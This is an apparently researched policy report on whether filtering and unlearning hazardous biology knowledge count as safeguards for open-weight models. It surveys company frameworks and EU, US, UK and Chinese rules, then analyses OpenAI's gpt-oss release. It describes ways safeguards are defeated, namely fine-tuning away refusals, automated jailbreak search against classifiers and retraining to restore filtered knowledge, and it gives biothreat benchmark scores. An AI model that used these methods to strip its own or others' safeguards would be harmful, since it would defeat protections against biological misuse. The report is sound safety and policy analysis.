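OpenAI says it included the requirement to stay ahead of rivals on safety to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The requirement would limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards in response to a careless competitor, but the competitor would still set the level that OpenAI had to beat. If OpenAI released a model's weights under the lower standard, it couldn't return to its old standard for that model, even if the competitor later improved its safeguards.

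### The new version OpenAI announced in August

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Axios also reported that most of the framework dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, promised an approach that would build on and go beyond the current framework, but gave no date for publishing it.

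The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. OpenAI linked to it in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, when declaring Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, uses the same categories and levels. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that both new models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

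OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Astra seems to have reached that level before the update, and OpenAI described its safeguards in a separate announcement. The company might do the same for a filtered open model and explain what it considers sufficient when it announces the release. Each announcement would then be at least as important as the framework for working out OpenAI's standard.

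The changes OpenAI described in August concern closer monitoring during training, stronger evidence that models behave as intended, and better isolation of its research computers. None involves removing knowledge from a model. They address the danger that a model might attack other systems during development, so they give little indication of whether the next version of the framework will keep filtering and unlearning as examples of safeguards.

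### Silence is not rejection

Google doesn't mention filtering, but this is weak evidence that it would reject a filtered model. Most of its examples are for models running on its own servers, where it has many other ways to prevent misuse. A developer in that position can list safeguards in detail without considering what would still work after someone downloaded the weights.

Anthropic's work on biological safeguards has a similar focus. Its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets from the company's safety roadmap, describes a test of the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic built an automated system to look for jailbreaks and compared it with participants in its bounty programme. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations. It took one or two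 days, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

Anthropic can use such results to improve the classifiers on its servers, but those classifiers wouldn't protect a model whose weights were public. The goal is about how well Anthropic tests its safeguards, so it doesn't show whether the company would accept filtering as one of them. Anthropic has at least investigated filtering, in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If automated systems can find jailbreaks this quickly, developers also have more reason to consider removing knowledge from hosted models, since a jailbreak is less useful when the model lacks the knowledge.

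Neither OpenAI nor Google has adopted a rule that rejects knowledge removal as a safeguard. Such a rule could make a company ignore filtering when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, or bar it from publishing any model that would have crossed the threshold without filtering. OpenAI's criticism of repeating capability tests and Google's warning about removable safeguards are both reasons to demand better evidence. A developer could try to provide it by showing how much data, skill and computing power it takes to restore the missing knowledge.

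## What do governments and codes of practice say about it?

Official texts mostly allow knowledge removal as a safeguard without requiring it. The European Union's code of practice, the most detailed of them, lists data filtering as an example and states that safeguards should withstand fine-tuning, but doesn't specify how much fine-tuning. China goes further and asks developers to keep weapons-related data out of training. American federal guidance is voluntary, and the White House left open-weight models out of the testing framework it completed in August 2026.

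The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York are binding. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Guidance from the US federal government, Britain and China is also voluntary, and the international scientific reports are only advisory.

### What the EU code asks of a safeguard

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the European market. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*,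 signatories get more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means, but the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

The most important rule for knowledge removal is Measure 5.1, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the Code. It requires signatories to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)" and to take into account "the model's release and distribution strategy". A safeguard that is good enough for a hosted model may therefore not be enough for one that anyone can download.

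The Code then gives eight examples of safeguards, starting with "filtering and cleaning training data". It illustrates this with data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. It doesn't mention data that could teach a model about weapons. The general phrase still covers filtering out hazardous biology data, but it is weak evidence that the drafters had this use in mind.

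The Code's list of safety mitigations doesn't name unlearning. Unlearning could count as changing a model's behaviour, which the Code illustrates with training a model to refuse, or as one of the "other emerging safety mitigations" in the last item. The experiments support grouping it with refusal training, because brief fine-tuning undid both about as easily, though developers who believe they have deleted the knowledge may object.

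The Code's preamble encourages precise methods but doesn't require them. It describes reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" as progress, and states that this takes more technical effort. That favours Rathi and Radford's token-level filter over a word search that discards papers on hepatitis.

### How a filtered model would fare under the Code

Every signatory of the Code must assess the risk that its model could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, even if it filtered the model's training data. The Code covers help that makes an attack easier for novices as well as help that makes one more destructive, so it isn't limited to novices as OpenAI's High threshold is.

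Signatories sort models into risk tiers defined mainly by capability, so a filtered model could fall into a lower tier and need fewer safeguards, much as it could under OpenAI's and Google's frameworks. But the Code also requires testers to try hard to bring out everything a model can do, and lists fine-tuning as one method. Testers must at least match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the kinds of tools its users are likely to have. For a filtered open-weight model, that should mean testing it after retraining and with a search tool.

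The result depends on whom the company expects to misuse the model, and signatories write their own scenarios. Testers may reasonably assume that a novice working alone couldn't assemble a dataset of the missing material. The filter protects much less against a skilled person who retrains the model and posts the result online. A company planning an open release would struggle to justify leaving out this second scenario.

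Under the Code, signatories should protect their weights from theft by outside attackers comparable to a team of roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code doesn't describe a comparable attacker for retraining. The computing AISI needed to restore its largest filtered protein model would have cost no more than €1,000.

The Code requires signatories to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their case depends on it, and to consider whether it will become less effective. A company that justified an open release by filtering alone would have to test the filter especially thoroughly. It would also have to leave a safety margin in case the model's abilities improve, the tests missed something, or people disable the safeguards. All three could easily happen to a filtered model after release. The Code requires an "appropriate"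 margin but lets the company decide its size.

Before release, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, the company describes the training data, the safeguards and their limitations, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have fully drawn out its abilities. For a filtered model, the company could do this by retraining the model on the missing material, which would take less computing power than training a second model on unfiltered data.

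A company can avoid some of this work, including evaluation by outsiders, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on general ability, even if it scores low on hazardous biology. Minor increases are allowed if they don't materially raise the risk. A much more capable model therefore can't qualify, even if it has been filtered. A filtered copy of an existing hosted model might meet the scoring rule, but publishing its weights would probably create new ways to misuse it, which could disqualify it.

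### What changes when the weights are public

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's basic duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this exemption doesn't cover the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Developers must therefore still assess these models even if they release them openly. The Code lists a model's release strategy and its "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as possible sources of risk.

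One of the Code's example safeguards is to hold back the weights at first. A developer could host a filtered model for a few months before releasing its weights. During that time the developer might discover jailbreaks, or see users pasting in the filtered-out material. It would learn much less about how easy the model is to retrain, unless it also let users fine-tune the hosted version.

The Code avoids the conflict in OpenAI's framework between protecting weights from theft and publishing them. A company has to protect a model's weights only until it publishes or securely deletes them. It doesn't have to protect them at all if people can already download a more capable model.

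If a company finds that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, its possible responses under the Code include withdrawing or recalling the model. Neither would affect copies that people had already downloaded. The Code also suggests monitoring software repositories and public forums to see how people use a model. A developer might find a retrained version of its filtered model this way and ask the website hosting it to remove it.

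The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese companies behind many of the best open-weight models aren't on the list. They still have to comply with the Act if they offer such models in Europe, but they can show compliance in another way.

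It is less clear whether the Act applies to biological models such as ESM3, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model is ambiguous. The EU's most detailed safeguard rules may therefore not cover the models whose developers have relied most openly on filtering.

### How much discretion the EU leaves to companies

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model for testing, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm WSGR. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

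In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce that risk. The office can use such requests to ask how a company tested a data filter, but the Code leaves release decisions to the company.

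The office has few people to check the answers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit. Stan also describes how open weights complicate enforcement, giving the example of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

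The Code's flexibility makes it harder for the office to compare results across companies, which use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (Sudarshan, Kara and colleagues, October 2026) found that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks.

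A company that relies on filtering could use this freedom to choose a favourable test. Filtering looked far more durable when researchers questioned retrained models about hazardous biology than when they measured how well such models predicted medical text, and a company could report only the first kind of test. The company also chooses the retraining data and how much recovery counts as failure.

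GovAI makes nine recommendations, and several of its priorities would narrow these choices. Companies would report how well their safeguards resist biological misuse, commit in advance to specific responses when a model crosses a threshold, and use a standard format to measure how much help a model gives. The AI Office would have to issue new guidance or revise the Code to put some of the recommendations into effect. Two other priorities, better evaluation of access for trusted users and monitoring after deployment, would help more with hosted models than with open weights.

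An earlier report, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, found no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. It recommends that companies report both how easily people can bypass a safeguard and how the model performs afterwards. For a filtered model, these would be the cost of retraining and the retrained model's score. Either number alone could mislead, since cheap retraining matters less if the retrained model is still little help. The report also recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way a company offers a model, so evidence that a filter works well enough on a hosted service wouldn't automatically justify publishing the weights.

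### American guidance and state laws

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president, recommended against restricting the open-weight models then available. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* explains that the agency wanted the government to monitor and study the risks. The advice leaves open how the government should respond to a later model that could seriously help novices with a biological weapon, and whether filtering would make such a model acceptable.

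The main federal guidance on safeguards is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), the example safeguards published with the first draft included filtering training data, limiting access to a model's capabilities and preventing theft. More than 70 experts commented on that draft before the institute released a second in January 2025. The second draft expanded the advice on evaluating models and included an appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

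NIST describes the guidance as voluntary best practices. In a March 2026 update to his article, Werner still listed the January 2025 draft as the latest version. A developer can cite the first draft as official support for considering filtering, but an example in a draft doesn't establish that filtering is enough to justify an open release.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the AI Safety Institute, also evaluates open-weight models. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that CAISI was looking for companies to run these models on its behalf, including new ones soon after their release. If such tests showed that a filter was ineffective, they would come too late for that model but could help the developer decide whether to publish its next one.

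California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, and review whether their safeguards are adequate before deployment. These risks include a model giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. The law doesn't mention filtering or unlearning, so developers can choose their own methods, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks. A company that advertised its data filtering as durable after its own tests had shown otherwise could therefore be in legal trouble.

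New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Both laws let outsiders learn what a developer claims about a safeguard, but the developer sets the technical standard.

### The White House's testing framework

President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 that called for a framework for testing advanced models before release. The order followed Anthropic's decision in April to limit access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the decision alarmed officials in Washington. The order relies on voluntary cooperation from companies and specifies that its testing provisions don't authorise "mandatory governmental licensing".

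The White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models focuses on hacking. PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 3 August that the administration had completed it. Officials went through it with AI companies the next day. The White House doesn't plan to publish it (Forlini, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026), so only participating companies will know the details.

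People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 5 August, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told the industry they were considering adding open-weight models, which were exempt at the time.

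The exemption still appeared to be in place on 13 August, when *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) criticised it and pointed out that it seemed to cover Chinese models widely used by American companies, as well as models from Meta and the American start-up Reflection AI. According to the latest public information, the White House has considered an extension but hasn't announced one.

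The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for models that developers can't recall. Companies may worry that a review would slow open releases, and the government has good reasons to want American open models to compete with Chinese ones. But a voluntary test wouldn't stop a developer from publishing, and it could reveal a weak filter before the model was released.

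Extending the framework might still do little for biological safety. Testers looking for hacking ability wouldn't necessarily retrain a model on virology papers. Developers also have little reason to try removing knowledge under the framework, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge about computer security. A developer with a filtered biology model would benefit more from an agreed biological test than from an invitation to join this review.

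### British, Chinese and international advice

The UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in February 2025. Under these principles, developers should first state what their safeguards need to achieve, then explain their plan, gather evidence that it works, decide how they will keep checking after deployment, and justify why all of this is sufficient. A developer that follows these steps has to say in advance how much protection it needs, so it can't simply report that it filtered the data or that the model scored badly on a test.

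The step after deployment is hardest for open weights. After release, a developer can keep trying to retrain its own copy and watch for new public datasets, but it has to account for later attacks when it decides whether to publish.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework calls for filtering more directly. The first version, from September 2024, recommends that developers select training data strictly and leave out sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Unlearning wouldn't satisfy this recommendation, because the model would already have trained on the material. The framework doesn't specify how much ordinary research developers should remove along with documents that explicitly discuss weapons. It is guidance rather than law, but it could matter a great deal for open-weight releases, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading models.

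Chinese policy also covers how people use AI, in addition to what models learn. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a five-tier risk classification that puts the use of AI to design pathogens in the "major" or "especially major" tier. China also added an article on AI safety to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025. Controls on use are harder to enforce, however, when people run a model privately.

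The same work describes a joint statement by scientists at the International Dialogue on AI Safety in London in April 2026. They urged governments to cooperate against biological misuse of AI, including on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would still work after a developer published a model's weights, because it happens at the company that makes the DNA. It could therefore support a case for releasing a filtered model, although it wouldn't make the filter harder to undo.

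The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, assesses the evidence for governments but doesn't set rules for companies. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, notes that models can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments. But it remains very uncertain how much this raises the risk of an attack, because making a weapon involves many practical difficulties. It is therefore also hard to say how much developers improve safety by removing knowledge from a model.

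### Filtering and unlearning under the same label

Most of these texts don't distinguish clearly between filtering and unlearning. The table includes the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a guide from an industry body, because it puts both methods in a single category.

| Text | Force | How it treats knowledge removal |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Requires providers to reduce systemic risk, names neither method |
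| California's SB 53 | Binding law | Requires developers to describe their safeguards, names neither method |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, helps show compliance | Names filtering but not unlearning |
| NIST's guidance on misuse | Voluntary, still a draft | First draft gave filtering as an example |
| UK principles on safeguards | Voluntary | Apply the same steps to any safeguard |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary | First version asks developers to exclude weapons data from training |
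| Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy | Industry guide | Groups changes to weights and to training together |
| International scientific reports | Advice | 2024 interim report suggested tests for unlearning |

The Frontier Model Forum uses the category "capability limitation" for changes to a model's weights or training that are meant to keep it from having harmful biological knowledge or abilities. Grouping methods by purpose is reasonable, and the Forum explicitly avoids ranking them by effectiveness. But a regulator that used the category to decide how much evidence to require would overlook differences in what an attacker needs to undo each method.

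The Code's robustness test could account for this difference without naming either method. A company would have to show that fine-tuning on ordinary biology doesn't bring back unlearned knowledge, and that people are unlikely to find and use the data needed to undo the filtering. But the AI Office would have to insist on both kinds of evidence, because the Code leaves companies to design the tests.

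*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policies on open-weight models, concludes that current governance frameworks aren't equipped for models that developers can't recall and whose safeguards people can remove. Rules that mention filtering solve only part of this problem. A regulator also needs to specify who might try to undo the filtering, what data and computing power they would have, and what level of capability afterwards would make the model's release unacceptable.

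## What part did filtering play in OpenAI's release of gpt-oss?

Filtering played little part in OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. The company filtered the model's training data, but it justified publishing the weights in August 2025 by measuring what the model could do after adversarial fine-tuning. It never claimed that the filter kept the model below the company's High threshold. It also didn't train an unfiltered version for comparison, so the published results don't show how much the filter contributed.

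### What OpenAI filtered

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone modify them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't say which subjects it included under those headings, how the filters recognised a hazardous document, how much they removed or how often they were wrong. EleutherAI published most of these details for a model less than a tenth the size of gpt-oss-120b.

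OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of text it used from several datasets of ordinary biology, according to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. This is a much milder measure than filtering, because the model still trains on a great many biology papers, and most important facts appear in more than one.

OpenAI said it had filtered the training data to make the model safer, but did not estimate how much safer.

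### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are of little use for judging a model that anyone can retrain. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's own training tools.

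OpenAI's researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then tried to make it as good at biology as they could by training it to search the web while it reasoned and giving it extra practice on biology tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever led to good answers. Unlike EleutherAI's retraining on scientific papers, reinforcement learning mainly helps a model use what it knows or can look up.

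Four tests measured the result. One consists of multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people usually pick up in a laboratory. Another requires long answers about the stages of making and using a biological weapon. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find mistakes in published laboratory protocols. TroubleshootingBench sets the same task with protocols that scientists had used themselves and that aren't available online. The table gives the scores in per cent.

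| Model | Practical knowledge | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before tampering | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and extra biology | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
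| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

OpenAI calculated the expert figures differently from test to test, so they are only rough markers. The score of zero reflects refusals, not ignorance.

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web search. The extra biology training added less than five points on any test. Web search also makes the filter's effect harder to see, because the model could look up facts it had never learned.

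### The argument for release

OpenAI's reasoning comes down to four claims, and the filter matters to some of them more than others.

| Claim | Evidence | Does it depend on the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below High as released | OpenAI's capability tests | Yes, if filtering lowered the scores |
| A tampered version is still weaker than o3 | The four tests above | Yes, and also on attackers not restoring what the filter removed |
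| o3 is itself below High | An earlier finding by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No |
| The release adds little to what open models can already do | Comparison with three Chinese models | Only if filtering lowered the scores |

The finding that o3 falls below the High threshold comes from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first that the company issued under the 2025 version of its framework. METR (2025), which reviewed the fine-tuning study, describes o3 as close to High, so a model "weaker than o3" could still be quite near the threshold.

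The tampered model trailed o3 by 11 points on ProtocolQA and by 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench, but on the other two tests the difference was about a point or less. Wallace and colleagues write that the tampered model was one point ahead on practical knowledge, but the scores they plot show o3 ahead by 1.2. The claim that the tampered model was weaker therefore rests mainly on its ability to find mistakes in protocols. That ability matters because a novice whose experiment has failed needs help finding what went wrong.

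Outside tests showed a smaller lead for o3. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped to run four more evaluations, and the tampered model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored higher on knowledge of human pathogens (53.6% against o3's 49.0%) and lower on questions that only a few specialists can answer (47.9% against 54.8%). The model card reports that SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual testing, still found gpt-oss below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". That assessment may well be right, but it is less precise than a difference in scores.

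The comparison with other open models is stronger. Qwen 3 Thinking beat the tampered gpt-oss on the long-form questions, and Kimi K2 came within about a point of it on practical knowledge. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned these models or let them search the web, so the table probably understates how capable they could be made. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of all three other models even before tampering.

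OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the tampered version of gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do. If OpenAI had finished a little earlier, it would have had a harder time justifying the release, even with the same model and the same filter.

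### A measured capability, not a credited safeguard

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cleared gpt-oss based on its capability rather than its safeguards. The group reviewed the fine-tuning results and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry even after "robust fine-tuning". OpenAI therefore did not have to show, and did not try to show, that its safeguards would prevent severe harm.

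In the model card, OpenAI lists filtering among its approaches to safety training, next to trained refusals. It then warns that malicious actors can fine-tune open models, and turns to the tests. Filtering could have helped the case for release only by lowering the model's scores on them, and nobody had to estimate by how much. The release is therefore a precedent for testing a filtered model after tampering, but not for accepting knowledge removal as a safeguard on a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to publish.

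Wallace and colleagues say their study wasn't meant to settle the risk level, which OpenAI also judges from other evidence. OpenAI's August 2025 summary of the study said the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, omits that phrase and says only that the results led the researchers to believe the net new harm was limited.

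### The missing unfiltered model

OpenAI tested the filter only indirectly, by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, one of its hosted models. The two models do about equally well on general science and mathematics, but OpenAI had not filtered o4-mini's biology data in the same way. If the filtering had mattered, o4-mini should have been better at biology than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues tested o4-mini with its refusals removed and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

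They drew two conclusions from this. Reducing the biology data had not brought easy safety gains, but an attacker might not gain much by putting the data back either. Both are reasonable guesses about the halved datasets. We can infer much less about the filter for weapons-related material, because OpenAI doesn't say whether o4-mini's training data went through the same one. It may have, since the filter came from GPT-4o, which predates both o4-mini and gpt-oss. These two models also differ in other ways that could hide an effect, whereas EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute compared models that were identical except for the filter.

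Virology results also suggest that the filter left a good deal of knowledge in place. The model card reports that gpt-oss beat the average human score of 40% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. On SecureBio's text-only virology test, the version without refusals scored about 42% before it had web search, roughly the same as DeepSeek R1. These results are consistent with at least three explanations. The filter may have removed only a narrow band of weapons material and never been meant to cover ordinary virology, a model this large may be able to work out much of what it hasn't read, or the filter may have done very little.

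Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, so an unfiltered copy would have been expensive. But gpt-oss-20b took a little over a tenth as many. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, estimates that the computing for the smaller model cost between $420,000 and $840,000, less than the budget OpenAI gave its hypothetical attacker. Comparing filtered and unfiltered versions of the smaller model would probably have understated the filter's effect at full size, but it would have been much better evidence than o4-mini.

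OpenAI also did not try the cheaper experiment of training gpt-oss further on the documents the filter had removed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that this might have raised the scores more than reinforcement learning did.

OpenAI's tampering test left out the filtered material, which matters more if the filter worked well. If the filter removed very little of the relevant knowledge, the tampered model already had most of it, and OpenAI's scores are a fair estimate of the worst case. If it removed a lot, the model was safer at release, but someone with the missing papers might be able to make gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI's researchers did, so the scores are less reliable as an upper limit.

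### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed its plans to METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang before it finished the tests. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

Several of these changes made the study noticeably better. OpenAI gave the model more practice at finding mistakes in protocols and added TroubleshootingBench, whose questions the model couldn't have seen in training. OpenAI also switched to a newer version of the virology test, stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and reported refusals separately from wrong answers.

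In the model card, OpenAI explains why it turned down the other three urgent requests. It had already tried giving the model several attempts at each step on some tests, and expected little benefit from doing so on all of them. It saw little point in further comparing refusals by open and closed models, because its closed models rarely refused the harmless questions that make up most of the tests. It also declined to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High. OpenAI agreed with a reviewer that the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but said that removing it would leave a major gap.

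The decision on ProtocolQA mattered because, as METR points out, it was the only one of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Without it, o3 would have been above the experts on every remaining test, and "weaker than o3" would have been much less reassuring. TroubleshootingBench has since provided some independent support, as o3 scores below the experts there too.

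METR's main unresolved complaint is about the threshold for calling a model High. It asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria, including which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes the decision through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

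None of the recommendations that OpenAI and METR describe concerns the pretraining filter. This isn't surprising, because OpenAI accepted only suggestions about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, and it had to be able to carry them out within 14 working days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited comments on safeguards. METR says it was not asked to judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, and didn't. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed one reference to an early draft from that account and says its conclusions stayed the same.

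The study's definition of an attacker also leaves out people who use a version of the model that someone else has retrained. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Such a company would have good reasons to restore the biology knowledge that filtering had removed, and the expertise to do it well, and others could then download the result without doing that work.

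### Criticism after the release

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had asked the right questions, provided that a bad answer would really have stopped the release. In his view, a developer should check both that a tampered model is below an absolute limit and that it doesn't make things substantially worse than they already are. He objected to how the relative test works over time, because each company can publish a model slightly better than the best available, and that model then becomes the standard for the next release. He also thought the gain on one of the tests looked substantial, and noted that gpt-oss is much smaller and cheaper to run than Kimi K2, so the two may not be equally useful even if they score the same.

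Wallace and colleagues anticipated the first point, warning that a series of open releases could reach the High or Critical level without any single one looking like a big step. They say developers should therefore consider absolute risk too. The case for releasing gpt-oss thus depends almost entirely on the claim about absolute risk. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests but still saw about a 25% chance that people would in hindsight consider the model High. Even so, Greenblatt thought the release would do more good than harm.

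Others gave OpenAI credit for doing the work at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, praised the company for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside advice and saying which parts of that advice it had followed. David Manheim, another commentator on AI risk, called the release about as responsible as possible, but added that this was "a very low bar".

*Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, objects more broadly that the decision rested entirely on the developer's judgement, with no shared standard to guide it. OpenAI had delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing. Since the release, people have published hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. These versions support OpenAI's decision to ignore refusals when it estimated the worst case, but they don't show whether the filter worked.

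### If the model had scored High

If OpenAI wanted to release a stronger model that would be High without filtering but tested below High with it, it could make the same argument as for gpt-oss. That argument would now depend on the filter. The most obvious attack would be to train the model on the removed material, so OpenAI's tampering test would have to do the same and show that the model still stayed below the threshold. Omitting this step for gpt-oss was justified only if the filter made little difference, which OpenAI assumed more than it demonstrated.

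It would also need a new basis for comparison. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with o3 because o3 was a strong model that it had already placed below High. Its leading models are no longer below High. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that later model about 54% on the virology test. The most heavily trained version of gpt-oss scored 36%, though the questions may not have been the same. A model more capable than o3 could be weaker than some High model and still be High itself, so OpenAI would have to compare it directly with the threshold. Outsiders could check the result only if the company published the criteria METR asked for.

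If the tampered model reached High despite the filter, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model's capability was below that threshold. It would have to argue from safeguards instead, and its researchers have already shown in the study that they could remove the model's refusals almost completely. The filter would be a poor substitute for those refusals, since the model would have reached High with it in place. OpenAI could point out that other open models were just as dangerous, but its own model would still be at High.

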